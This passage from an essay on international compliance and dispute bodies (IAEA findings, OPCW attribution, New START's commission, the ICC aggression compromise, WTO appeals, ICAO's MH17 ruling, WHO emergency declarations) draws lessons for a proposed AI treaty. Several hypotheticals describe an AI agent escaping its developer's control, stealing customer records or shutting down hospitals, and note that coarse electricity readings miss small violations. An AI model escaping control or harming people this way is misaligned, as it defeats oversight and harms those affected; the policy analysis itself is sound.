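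Iran benefited from the same reluctance, so favouritism towards American allies can't fully explain it either. ElBaradei reported Iran's "breaches" in November 2003, but the Board waited 22 months before finding non-compliance, while France, Germany and Britain negotiated with Iran. A more likely explanation is that a finding had become much more damaging between 1992 and 2004, because it now grouped a state with Iran and North Korea. Governments were willing to do that to Libya, which had bought bomb designs, but not to South Korea. Eight cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

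Goldschmidt would remove most of this discretion. Any special report on a particular state would count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General explicitly stated otherwise, and the Board would also belatedly find South Korea and Egypt non-compliant. Findlay objects that an automatic procedure would remove the flexibility that helped resolve several cases, and that a Director General could avoid it by including such a statement. The two disagree less than their tone suggests, because Findlay also wants the Board to report every case to the Security Council, even if only for information.

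Their common ground would suit an AI treaty. Whenever a state, such as A, reported that its own agent had escaped, the council could find a breach and show leniency only in the consequence. B could then cite an official record in its claim for the shipping company, and a later council could not deny that this kind of escape crosses the threshold. But governments might stop reporting their own breaches. Libya's experience was initially reassuring, since the United States lifted sanctions on it in the year of the finding and it joined the Security Council in 2008. It was probably less reassuring after 2011, when Western air strikes helped rebels overthrow Libya's government.

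The South Korean case also avoided the difficulty of attribution. The government's ignorance counted in its favour but was no defence, because a safeguards agreement requires the state to declare nuclear material no matter who is using it. An AI treaty could require A to declare every advanced agent on its territory. If a private company kept an agent secret, A would then be in breach, and nobody would have to show that A controlled the company.

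### Syria's reactor and the standard of proof

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States waited until the following April to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency that the building had been a nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had razed the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, and Syria refused further visits.

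The agency could have demanded a *special inspection*, but never did. ElBaradei saw no legal basis for one, although senior colleagues disagreed. Findlay cites a leaked American cable in which a British adviser warns the next Director General, Yukiya Amano, that he "cannot slay too many dragons at once". Iran was already taking up most of the agency's political capital. How a political body treats one state can therefore depend on which other states it is dealing with that year, so similar facts can lead to different treatment.

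In May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Fewer than half of its members voted in favour. Former officials said that acting on a "best assessment" instead of definite proof was new for the agency.

An AI council would need to be able to do the same, or a developer could defeat any complaint by deleting its logs. But the council would often have less evidence, because a company can wipe a server in minutes, whereas the uranium particles survived an air strike and a demolition crew. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating a data centre's computation from its electricity use, though they expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Electricity readings might reveal a giant training run, but they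 could not show that an agent had copied 4,000 customer records.

A larger difference is that the nuclear system has never had to judge its most powerful members in this way. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), which do not have to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. All eight cases concerned other states. An AI treaty, by contrast, could hardly exempt the countries where the leading AI developers are based.

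### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had failed for more than six years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Israel must have planned the attack long before the vote, so the finding can hardly have caused it. But governments that want to attack will look for an official finding to cite, and this is a risk for proposed AI treaties that would permit military strikes, such as MIRI's.

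The Board did not send its finding to the Security Council for fifteen months. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, describes reporting as mandatory under the Statute. It also says the Board postponed the report in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026 to give Iran time to change course. The Statute says the Board "shall report" but sets no deadline, as Goldschmidt points out in his account of a similar delay in 2005, so the Board can largely choose when to report. An AI treaty could fix this by setting a deadline.

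The Board finally reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Arab News, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The same three had opposed a resolution the previous November, which passed by 19 votes with 12 abstentions (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*). In June 2024, a year before the war, Russia and China had cast the only votes against a censure of Iran (The Iran Primer, *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, 2024). Russia and China voted against each time, even though the evidence changed a great deal over those two years. That looks more like loyalty than judgement, but a government that sincerely disliked public censure as a method might have voted the same way.

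It is hard to tell whether patience could have worked. The four sponsors say the Board's patience did not make Iran more cooperative, and that in the latest period Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody can observe how it would have treated inspectors without the attacks.

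UN sanctions had returned a year before the Board's report, by a different route. When the Security Council endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, it agreed to lift its earlier sanctions but adopted a procedure called *snapback*. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. In the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*, an American representative gave 27 September 2025 as the end of the thirty days. That November, the British ambassador in Vienna told the Board that six old resolutions were in force again (Kitsell (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*). Russia and China disputed that the procedure was valid.

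Snapback works like the change in world trade law that stopped states from blocking reports on disputes they had lost. An AI treaty could suspend chip sanctions on the same terms, so that they would return unless a vote prevented it. The difficulty is getting such a mechanism adopted. All the permanent members had to accept snapback in 2015, and that measure was directed at another state.

### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

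Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the convention. Its fact-finders could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but their mandate did not let them say who.

In 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Over the next two years its investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the extremist group Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent. Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the early findings in February 2017. That October, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, two days before they blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia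 correctly complained that the investigators had never visited the town, which was a real weakness in their evidence. More vetoes in November ended the investigation without fixing that weakness.

Western governments then took the matter to the conference of the convention's member states, where a two-thirds majority is enough and no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference instructed the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that this intruded on the Security Council's powers. In April 2020 a new investigation team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria ninety days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference suspended the country's right to vote and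 hold office in the organisation.

Russia could still block UN sanctions, but because attribution was now separate from punishment, it could no longer stop an official body from naming its ally Syria as responsible. The team went on to blame Syria for further attacks, including the one on Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. It also attributed an attack to Islamic State, which makes the team harder to dismiss as a Western instrument. National governments could use its reports to justify their own sanctions. But the penalty that followed, the suspension of Syria's vote in The Hague, was very small compared with the crime. Syria's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024, for reasons that had little to do with that penalty.

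The new power also applied unequally. Outside Syria, the OPCW's staff may help to identify perpetrators only when the state where the attack happened asks them to. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Russia in 2020, the OPCW confirmed that the poison was a Novichok-type nerve agent. It did not name a culprit. The request would have had to come from Russia, whose officials were the obvious suspects. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting inspectors identify the perpetrator of any incident without a request, or by letting the victim's government make the request.

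Attributing an attack to an AI developer would be harder in some ways than attributing a chemical attack. In several Syrian cases, investigators relied on the government being the only party that flew helicopters. Thousands of customers may run copies of the same AI agent, so identifying the model would not identify the user. Investigators also compared sarin from Khan Shaykhun with Syria's declared stockpile and found matching chemical traces. Investigators of an AI attack would need a similar reference sample, perhaps a sealed copy of every registered agent that they could run and compare with the attacking agent's behavior.

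### "Threat to the peace"

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". (The last is a finding about a state, unlike the crime of aggression, for which courts try individuals.) The Council can then do more than any other international body. It can impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42, and every UN member must carry out its binding decisions.

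The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the Security Council has almost complete discretion over what counts as one. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat. It could make the same finding about an AI agent that was shutting down hospitals, without waiting for an AI treaty and whether or not the agent's developer had broken any law. This flexibility is the main advantage of using the Council for AI cases, because diplomats in 1945 could not have written rules for AI agents.

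The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, and no veto from a permanent member, to make a finding under Article 39. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Article 39. If the agent had escaped from an American or Chinese company, that company's government could still vote on whether the escape threatened the peace.

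The Council's response to the nuclear agency's reports shows how selective it can be. The agency's Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. When the Board reported North Korea in 1993, the Council asked the country to comply, but imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb thirteen years later. When the Board reported Syria in 2011, the Council did nothing. Findlay mentions Syria's civil war as a reason, since it was a more urgent matter for the Council. But Russia had also argued, before the Board voted in Vienna, that the bombed site no longer existed and so could not threaten anyone.

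In almost every AI case, A's friends could likewise argue that the danger has passed, because A's developer will usually have shut the agent down by the time the Council meets. An AI treaty should therefore make the breach depend on what the agent did, so that shutting it down doesn't cause the finding to lapse.

The Council's response to chemical weapons in Syria was an even clearer case of selectivity. The Council put its threshold in writing in 2013, when it declared that the use of chemical weapons anywhere is a threat to international peace and security, and that it would impose measures if Syria failed to comply. By 2016 it also had findings from its own investigators, but Russia and China vetoed the sanctions. A precise threshold and good evidence may have other uses, but they cannot make a member with a veto apply the threshold to an ally.

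The Council is thus most likely to act on AI when no permanent member wants to protect the culprit, for example if a criminal gang ran the agent or if the developer's state had no powerful allies. Those cases are worth covering, but most people who want an AI treaty are worried about other cases, since the leading developers are American and Chinese.

### A commission of two

The nearest precedent for the two-power AI council in MIRI's draft is the Bilateral Consultative Commission of New START. That 2010 treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Diplomats, officers and technical experts from both countries met in the commission to settle questions about compliance. They decided everything by consensus, and no third party inspected or voted.

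Wasil and colleagues report that a similar commission under START I, an earlier treaty, had dealt successfully with its disputes. Its meetings were confidential, which presumably made it easier for officials to admit a mistake or drop a weak complaint. Both sides also wanted the treaty to continue, and each could retaliate if the other cheated.

New START's commission last met in October 2021. Inspections had stopped during the Covid pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In January 2023 the US State Department made the first formal American accusation under the treaty, telling Congress that Russia was not complying because it had refused both the inspections and a meeting of the commission. Russia suspended its participation the following month, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States later revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments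 said they would keep to the limits on weapons, but neither could properly check the other's compliance any more.

The State Department's finding that Russia had broken the treaty was one party's opinion, and no joint or neutral body ever confirmed it. The commission had also not resolved Russia's complaint about how the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted under the treaty. The American complaint was simple to judge, because it was about whether inspectors could enter bases. If two governments cannot reach a joint finding on that, they are unlikely to agree on whether one of their companies lost control of an AI agent.

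The commission broke down because of the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the treaty's limits. The United States and China have many other disputes, including Taiwan and the chip trade, and either could walk out of an AI council over one of them. MIRI's draft would be somewhat more resilient, because a technical body with its own staff would keep collecting evidence while the two governments were not speaking. But member governments could still veto what the staff wanted to do with that evidence.

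The United States and Russia could keep to New START's limits for a while without inspections because missiles and submarines are large, slow to build and visible to satellites. An AI developer can copy a model in hours, and satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing. If AI inspections stopped, each government would within weeks have reason to suspect others of secret training runs and to start its own.

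Countries outside New START had little need for a seat on its commission, since a missed inspection in Siberia did not directly harm a country like Brazil. Brazil would have more reason to want a seat if an escaped AI agent stole from a Brazilian bank, but a commission modeled on New START's would give it no right to complain or see the evidence.

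## Case histories of courts and court-like bodies

States wanted to punish leaders who start illegal wars, but a court cannot convict a leader of aggression without deciding that the leader's state committed it. The permanent members of the Security Council regarded that decision as the Council's own under Article 39 of the UN Charter, so governments spent years negotiating over whether a political body or a court should make it. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to negotiate the same question.

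### The compromise on aggression

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. When states adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, they listed aggression but could not agree on a definition or on who should establish that it had happened. The permanent members of the UN Security Council wanted no prosecution without a finding by the Council. Many other governments objected that each permanent member could then protect itself and its allies. Under one proposal, the International Court of Justice would have given the General Assembly an opinion if the Council stayed silent for six months. A working-group report from a 2010 conference in Kampala, published by the ICC, records another proposal to strengthen the check by the ICC's own pre-trial judges.

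The Kampala conference chose the pre-trial judges. Article 15 bis, which it added to the Rome Statute, applies when a member state refers a case or the prosecutor opens one without a referral. Under the text on the ICC's website and the rules it refers to, a case passes through these stages.

1. The prosecutor checks whether the Security Council has found that the state committed an act of aggression, and notifies the UN.
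2. If the Council has made that finding, the prosecutor may investigate.
3. If six months pass without a finding, the prosecutor needs permission from the Pre-Trial Division, which has six judges. For other crimes, three judges are enough.
4. The Council can still suspend the case under Article 16 of the Statute, for a year at a time.
5. If the case goes ahead, the judges decide for themselves whether there was aggression. No outside finding binds them.

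The UN Security Council has to adopt a resolution to stop a case, so any permanent member can keep the case going by vetoing that resolution. This reverses the effect of the veto, as snapback did for the sanctions on Iran.

However, the compromise covers very few conflicts. Article 15 bis excludes the nationals of states outside the ICC, even if those states invade a member, and lets members opt out. When states activated the provision, they also excluded members that had not ratified the Kampala amendments, so both the aggressor and its victim must have ratified them. Only 49 of the ICC's 125 members had done so by July 2025, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025). If two states were drawn at random from the world's roughly 195, the chance that both had ratified would be (49/195) × (48/194), or about 6%. The share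 of actual wars covered may well be smaller, since the United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the ICC.

Ukraine had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court (ICC), so the court's judges could issue a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the alleged deportation of children, which is a war crime. They cannot try him for starting the war, because Russia is not an ICC member. The UN Security Council could refer the case to the court, but Russia would veto it. Such a referral also covers non-members, as crimeofaggression.info's *Frequently asked questions* explains. In June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a separate tribunal for the crime of starting the war. Opinio Juris' *A Historic Chance Missed* (2025) cites the need for that tribunal as evidence that the ICC's limits have fragmented international justice.

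The ICC's members reviewed the limits in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu had proposed that ratification by either the state where the conduct occurred or the state of the accused should be enough. In the random example, that would raise the chance from 6% to 44%. The members adopted no amendment, but agreed by consensus to take stock in 2027 and to consider the proposal at a special session in 2029. *Outcome of the Special Session*, published by crimeofaggression.info, a site that campaigned for the change, names France, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and Japan as the states that blocked it. The resolution records that some members regard the present rules as a balance that states agreed in Kampala.

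Since no prosecutor has ever opened an aggression investigation, nobody knows how well the six-month rule works. The episode is better evidence of what governments will accept. If the campaigners are right about who blocked the change, even governments that support the ICC and let it try their nationals for war crimes were unwilling to go further on aggression. An AI treaty with similar exclusions would not help state B if state A had stayed out. Six months is also far too long to wait when an AI agent has escaped control, but drafters could shorten the wait to a few days and keep the reversed veto.

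### Three rules on who can stop a trade ruling

World trade law has twice changed its rule on blocking rulings, so it is possible to compare what governments did under each version. Under GATT, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), losing governments could block a panel's report but often accepted it, partly because they expected to bring complaints of their own. They blocked more reports from the 1980s onwards. Since 1995, only a consensus that includes the winner can stop a report, and no such consensus has ever formed. In exchange, losers gained the right to appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven members.

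The third version of the trade dispute system came about without any amendment. WTO members appoint the Appellate Body by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments from 2017. It complained that the body missed its deadlines, treated its own decisions as precedent and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. By 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body had fewer than the three members it needs to hear a case. A panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

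| Period | Who can stop a ruling | Complaints | What happened to rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, 1948–1994 | The loser, by refusing consensus | About 300, or 6 a year | Losers accepted many and blocked others |
| WTO, 1995 to December 2019 | All members together | 593, or 24 a year | Members never rejected one |
| WTO since December 2019 | The loser, by appealing | 5 to 10 a year from 2020 to 2024 | Roughly thirty stuck on appeal |

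A long dispute over bananas shows what changed when losing governments could no longer block trade rulings. The European Community lost two GATT cases about its import rules, in 1993 and 1994, and blocked both reports. Several governments complained again under the WTO, and in 1997 Europe lost an appeal that it could not block. The WTO then let the United States impose retaliatory tariffs on $191 million of European trade a year. The new rule gave the winners a binding decision and bargaining power, but Europe did not reach a settlement with the Latin American producers until 2009.

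The table cannot isolate the effect of the blocking rule. The WTO has more members than GATT had, and its agreements also cover services and intellectual property, so some increase in complaints was likely anyway. Complaints later fell from 39 in 2018 to 5 in 2020, but American steel tariffs had produced a burst of complaints in 2018, and the pandemic distracted governments in 2020. But complaints remained low after the pandemic, which suggests that governments see less point in winning a ruling that the loser can suspend. Acceptance is harder to measure. Posner and Yoo's figures, which show higher compliance under the WTO than under GATT, date from 2005 and so don't cover the period after 2019.

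The United States disabled the Appellate Body, but other governments have also blocked rulings by appealing to it. The European Union (EU) did so in 2020 after losing to Russia, and Indonesia did so in 2022 after losing to the EU over nickel exports. The EU, China and others agreed in 2020 to send their appeals to arbitrators instead, but the arrangement binds only the governments that join it, and the United States has not joined.

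The WTO's founders removed the losing party's veto over dispute reports but left every member a veto over the appointment of judges. An AI treaty could prevent such a veto from leaving its court without judges by electing them by majority, or by keeping them in office until their successors take office. It could also let the first ruling stand if nobody hears the appeal within 90 days.

### The security exception

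Even a working appeal court would have had trouble with governments that say a dispute concerns their security. Article XXI of GATT, which still applies under the WTO, contains a partly self-judging security exception. It covers only certain circumstances, such as "war or other emergency in international relations", and for decades governments disagreed about whether a panel could examine a government's security claim at all.

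A panel first ruled on the security exception in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the exception, and the United States, which took part as a third party, argued that the panel had no authority to review Russia's claim. The panel disagreed. It first asked whether an emergency objectively existed. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, a threat of armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability around a state, and excluded ordinary political or economic disputes. It then asked whether Russia had stated its security interests in good faith, and whether the restrictions could plausibly protect them. If these conditions were met, Russia alone could judge whether the restrictions were necessary.

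Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the test. The judgment therefore required nothing of Russia, and its critics could say that a panel will always find for the state that invokes security. A 2020 ruling weakened that criticism. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in ties with Qatar was an emergency, and that the emergency justified measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a television service that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes.

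In December 2022, WTO panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye about American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had cited national security and a worldwide glut of metal. The panels found that the glut was not an emergency in international relations, and another panel found no such emergency in a case about American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The US Trade Representative's office replied that it would not cede judgements about essential security to WTO panels and did not intend to remove the tariffs. In January 2023 the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so the rulings never took effect.

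States would likely raise the same defence in AI disputes. That same December, China complained to the WTO about American limits on exports of advanced chips, and the United States answered that national security was not suitable for the WTO to settle. In the invented case, B might ban AI services from A after the break-in and claim an emergency. Under the 2019 test, the theft of 4,000 customer records would probably not qualify as one, but it might if the agent had also shut down B's ports while both armies were on alert at the border. A could invoke another part of Article XXI, which lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security. If an AI treaty copied that clause, A could refuse to hand over the developer's test records, and a tribunal might have nothing to examine.

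The 2019 panel also said that it did not matter who had caused the emergency, so Russia could rely on a crisis it had done much to create. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues against such results. He points to an International Law Commission draft rule that bars an aggressor from suspending a treaty because of its own war if the suspension would benefit it, and he would apply the same principle to security exceptions. The principle is attractive, but before applying it, a panel of trade specialists would have to identify the aggressor, a question that states could barely agree to let the ICC decide.

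### Governments as judges of air law

Pezzano's article is mainly about aviation, where governments act as judges. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), 36 governments elected by the organisation's assembly, supervises standards for airports and aircraft. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, it also decides legal disputes between states if negotiation fails. A Council member cannot vote on a dispute to which it is a party, whereas a member of the council in MIRI's draft AI treaty can. Either side may appeal the ICAO Council's decision to the ICJ or to an arbitral tribunal.

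Qatar used this procedure after Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to its aircraft in June 2017. The four states replied that the closures were lawful countermeasures against Qatar's breaches of other agreements, including on terrorism, and that an aviation body had no jurisdiction over those breaches. In June 2018 the Council rejected their objections in a secret ballot, by 23 votes to 4 with 6 abstentions, and gave no reasons.

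The four states appealed, and the ICJ unanimously rejected their appeal in *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2020). It issued a nearly identical judgment on a related treaty the same day. The Court held that whether the Council can hear a case depends on the complaint. A defendant cannot remove the case by choosing a defence from another area of law, because defendants would then control the Council's jurisdiction. The Council may therefore consider matters outside aviation if it must do so to decide an aviation dispute. By the same reasoning, A could not prevent an AI council from hearing a case about the break-in by describing it as part of an intelligence operation.

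The Court noted that the Council's members represent governments and that the power to settle disputes does not make it "a judicial institution in the proper sense of that term". The appellants had complained that the Council voted by secret ballot, without deliberating or giving reasons. The Court did not annul the decision, because the Council had correctly answered objective questions of law and its procedure had not fundamentally prejudiced a fair process. But it added that future decisions should state their reasons in fact and law.

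That request for reasons is hard to combine with a secret ballot. Qatar itself had told the Court that the absence of reasons followed naturally from the secrecy. A secret vote makes it harder for a powerful government to punish a delegate who votes against it, but 23 delegates may each have a different reason, and a later claimant cannot rely on any of them. An AI council could have independent lawyers draft a reasoned decision first and then vote secretly on whether to adopt it.

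The appeal also has to be thorough. On the preliminary questions in Qatar's case, the ICJ asked whether the Council's decision was correct, a stricter test than whether the Council had acted reasonably. This works well for pure questions of law, but when the dispute is about who fired a missile, judges have to decide how much of the evidence to re-examine.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. A joint team from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine concluded in 2018 that the launcher came from a Russian army unit. Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the ICAO Council in March 2022 under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

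The Council found against Russia on 12 May 2025, the first time it had decided the merits of a dispute between states, according to ICAO (2025). On 30 June it ordered the parties to negotiate reparations (the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*). Australia and the Netherlands asked Russia in August to begin the talks. Russia did not respond and instead appealed to the ICJ on 18 September (The Brussels Times' *EU renews MH17 justice call as Russia contests reparations years later*).

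Russia mainly argues that the Council had no jurisdiction because Article 89 of the Convention preserves states' freedom of action in war. As a fallback, it disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the extent of the Council's powers, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The Council had reasoned that military operations do not violate Article 3 bis if they comply with international humanitarian law. Pezzano doubts that his argument about aggressors will settle the appeal, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

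The appeal was still in its written stage in mid-2026. Russia's foreign ministry said it filed its written case on 29 June, according to the state news agency TASS (*ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*). Its spokeswoman complained that Council members are government representatives, not independent judges, and that the Council relied on an investigation by states hostile to Russia. The first complaint is accurate, and the ICJ said much the same in 2020. The second has merit, since the Netherlands and Australia both helped run the investigation and brought the case. But Russia stopped taking part in the Council's proceedings in 2024, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports, and so gave up its chance to challenge the evidence there.

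On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held Russia responsible for the same attack. A council of governments and a court of independent judges had reached the same answer within two months of each other. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring about the Council, but only to a limited extent, because both bodies drew on the same international investigation and would have shared its errors.

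The same facts can lead to different results under different treaties. In January 2024 the ICJ decided a case in which Ukraine had accused Russia of financing terrorism, including by supplying the missile that shot down flight MH17. The Court did not rule on who was responsible for MH17, because it read "funds" in the treaty as excluding weapons. A victim of an AI agent could likewise lose under a treaty on computer break-ins and win under one on AI safety, even if all the judges accepted the same facts.

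Earlier shootdowns make it harder to believe that the ICAO Council treats like cases alike. After a Soviet fighter destroyed a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, the Council condemned the use of armed force. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290, it deplored a tragic accident without condemning anyone. The cases did differ, in that the American crew mistook the airliner for an attacking warplane during a battle, whereas the Soviet pilot had followed his target for some time. But the United States was also far more influential in aviation than the Soviet Union. The Council was making political statements and did not have to explain how the cases differed, so it is impossible to tell how much that influence mattered.

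The case against Iran should provide a more informative comparison. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought it before the Council after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176 people. In April 2025, Iran appealed to the ICJ against the Council's decision on its preliminary objection (ICJ (2025)). If the Council reaches the merits, it will have to apply Article 3 bis to a second state, and its reasons can be compared with those it gave in the Russian case.

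### Do strong courts drive states away?

Some critics of independent tribunals argue that powerful states will abandon any court that keeps ruling against them. Their best example is the WTO's Appellate Body, which the United States made unable to function after losing many disputes about its anti-dumping duties. But defendants lose at least part of most WTO cases, so these losses are not good evidence that the judges singled out the United States. The United States also won most of the cases it brought, but the losses evidently mattered more to it.

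The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear the Nicaragua case. Burundi left the ICC in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, each after its prosecutor had begun to examine events there.

These cases show that a ruling, or even the prospect of one, can lead a state to leave, but not that states usually do. The ICC still had 125 members in 2025. The United States stayed in the WTO after disabling its appeal body. Russia has stayed in ICAO and even tried to regain a seat on its Council a few months after the MH17 decision, winning 87 of the 93 votes it needed (AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*). It might have wanted the seat to influence later decisions, but it also has practical reasons to stay in ICAO, since its airlines depend on common rules for international flights.

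Powerful states sometimes comply as well. China lost a WTO case in 2014 about its restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It removed its export quotas and duties the following year. This is a useful precedent for AI because the materials were strategically important and China could have withstood the consequences of refusing. But the restrictions had become less effective by then, partly because of smuggling, so China probably gave up less by complying than it would have a few years earlier.

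How much a state loses by ignoring a ruling depends on which state won the case. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend $21 million a year in obligations towards the United States. The sum was trivial for the United States, and years later Antigua was still asking for a settlement. A ruling under an AI treaty might end the same way if the losing state were as powerful as the United States. The winner would have better prospects if every member of the treaty could respond to noncompliance, for instance by restricting the losing state's access to chips.

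Compliance rates can make a court look better or worse than it is, because they leave out the states that never joined. Suppose a strict AI court secures compliance in 90% of its cases, but its members host only 20% of the world's advanced developers. A more accommodating court secures compliance in 50% of its cases, and its members host 80% of developers. If cases arise in proportion to the number of developers, the strict court corrects 18% of the world's violations and the accommodating one 40%. This comparison favours caution about strong courts, but it assumes that the accommodating court still rules against powerful states when they break the treaty. If it avoids half of those rulings to keep its members, its share falls to 20%, barely above the strict court's 18%.

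Drafters can also make exit less useful. A state that leaves the ICC remains answerable for crimes committed while it was a member. The Philippines' withdrawal therefore did not protect its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, whom the Philippine police arrested on an ICC warrant in March 2025. His successor's government cooperated after a political feud with the Duterte family, and a successor loyal to Duterte would probably have refused. If an AI treaty had the same rule, A could still leave after the break-in, but B's claim would remain valid, and a later government in A might pay it.

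## Statistical studies of consistency across cases and states

Eight nuclear cases and a few downed airliners are not enough to establish whether a council treats similar cases the same way. Researchers have better data from fields where officials repeatedly apply the same legal text. They have compared declarations of health emergencies, counted the votes of international judges, and analysed hundreds of thousands of asylum decisions.

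### Three criteria for a health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under a treaty called the International Health Regulations. The treaty's three criteria are all standards: the event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General convenes a committee of outside experts for each outbreak and makes the final decision after hearing their advice.

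A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, for example on travel. These do not bind governments, and Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) notes that states have failed to follow them in past emergencies.

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the official statements from 66 committee meetings on nine outbreaks between 2009 and early 2020, and recorded which criteria the committee had mentioned or implied in each statement. The table gives some of the results.

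| Outbreak | Criteria the committee affirmed | Emergency declared? |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, April 2009 | All three | Yes |
| MERS, a new coronavirus, 2013–2015 | International spread; a coordinated response by implication | No |
| Ebola in West Africa, August 2014 | All three | Yes |
| Zika, February 2016 | None | Yes |
| Yellow fever, 2016 | International spread; need for more international support | No |
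| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, June 2019 | Extraordinary; international spread; need for more international support | No |

The committees also interpreted the same words differently. They considered H1N1 and Zika "extraordinary" partly because scientists knew little about the viruses, but no committee used that word for MERS, which was also poorly understood. They counted the annual pilgrimage to Mecca as a risk of international spread for polio but apparently not for MERS.

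These findings are better evidence of the committees' published reasons than of how they made their decisions. Mullen and colleagues left out press conferences, and the members may have discussed every criterion in private. The Zika committee was worried about a suspected link with neurological disorders, which could justify treating Zika differently from yellow fever. Its first statement did not relate this link to the legal test, but its November 2016 statement indicated that the members considered the link an extraordinary event. The sample is also effectively smaller than 66 meetings, because 22 of them were about polio.

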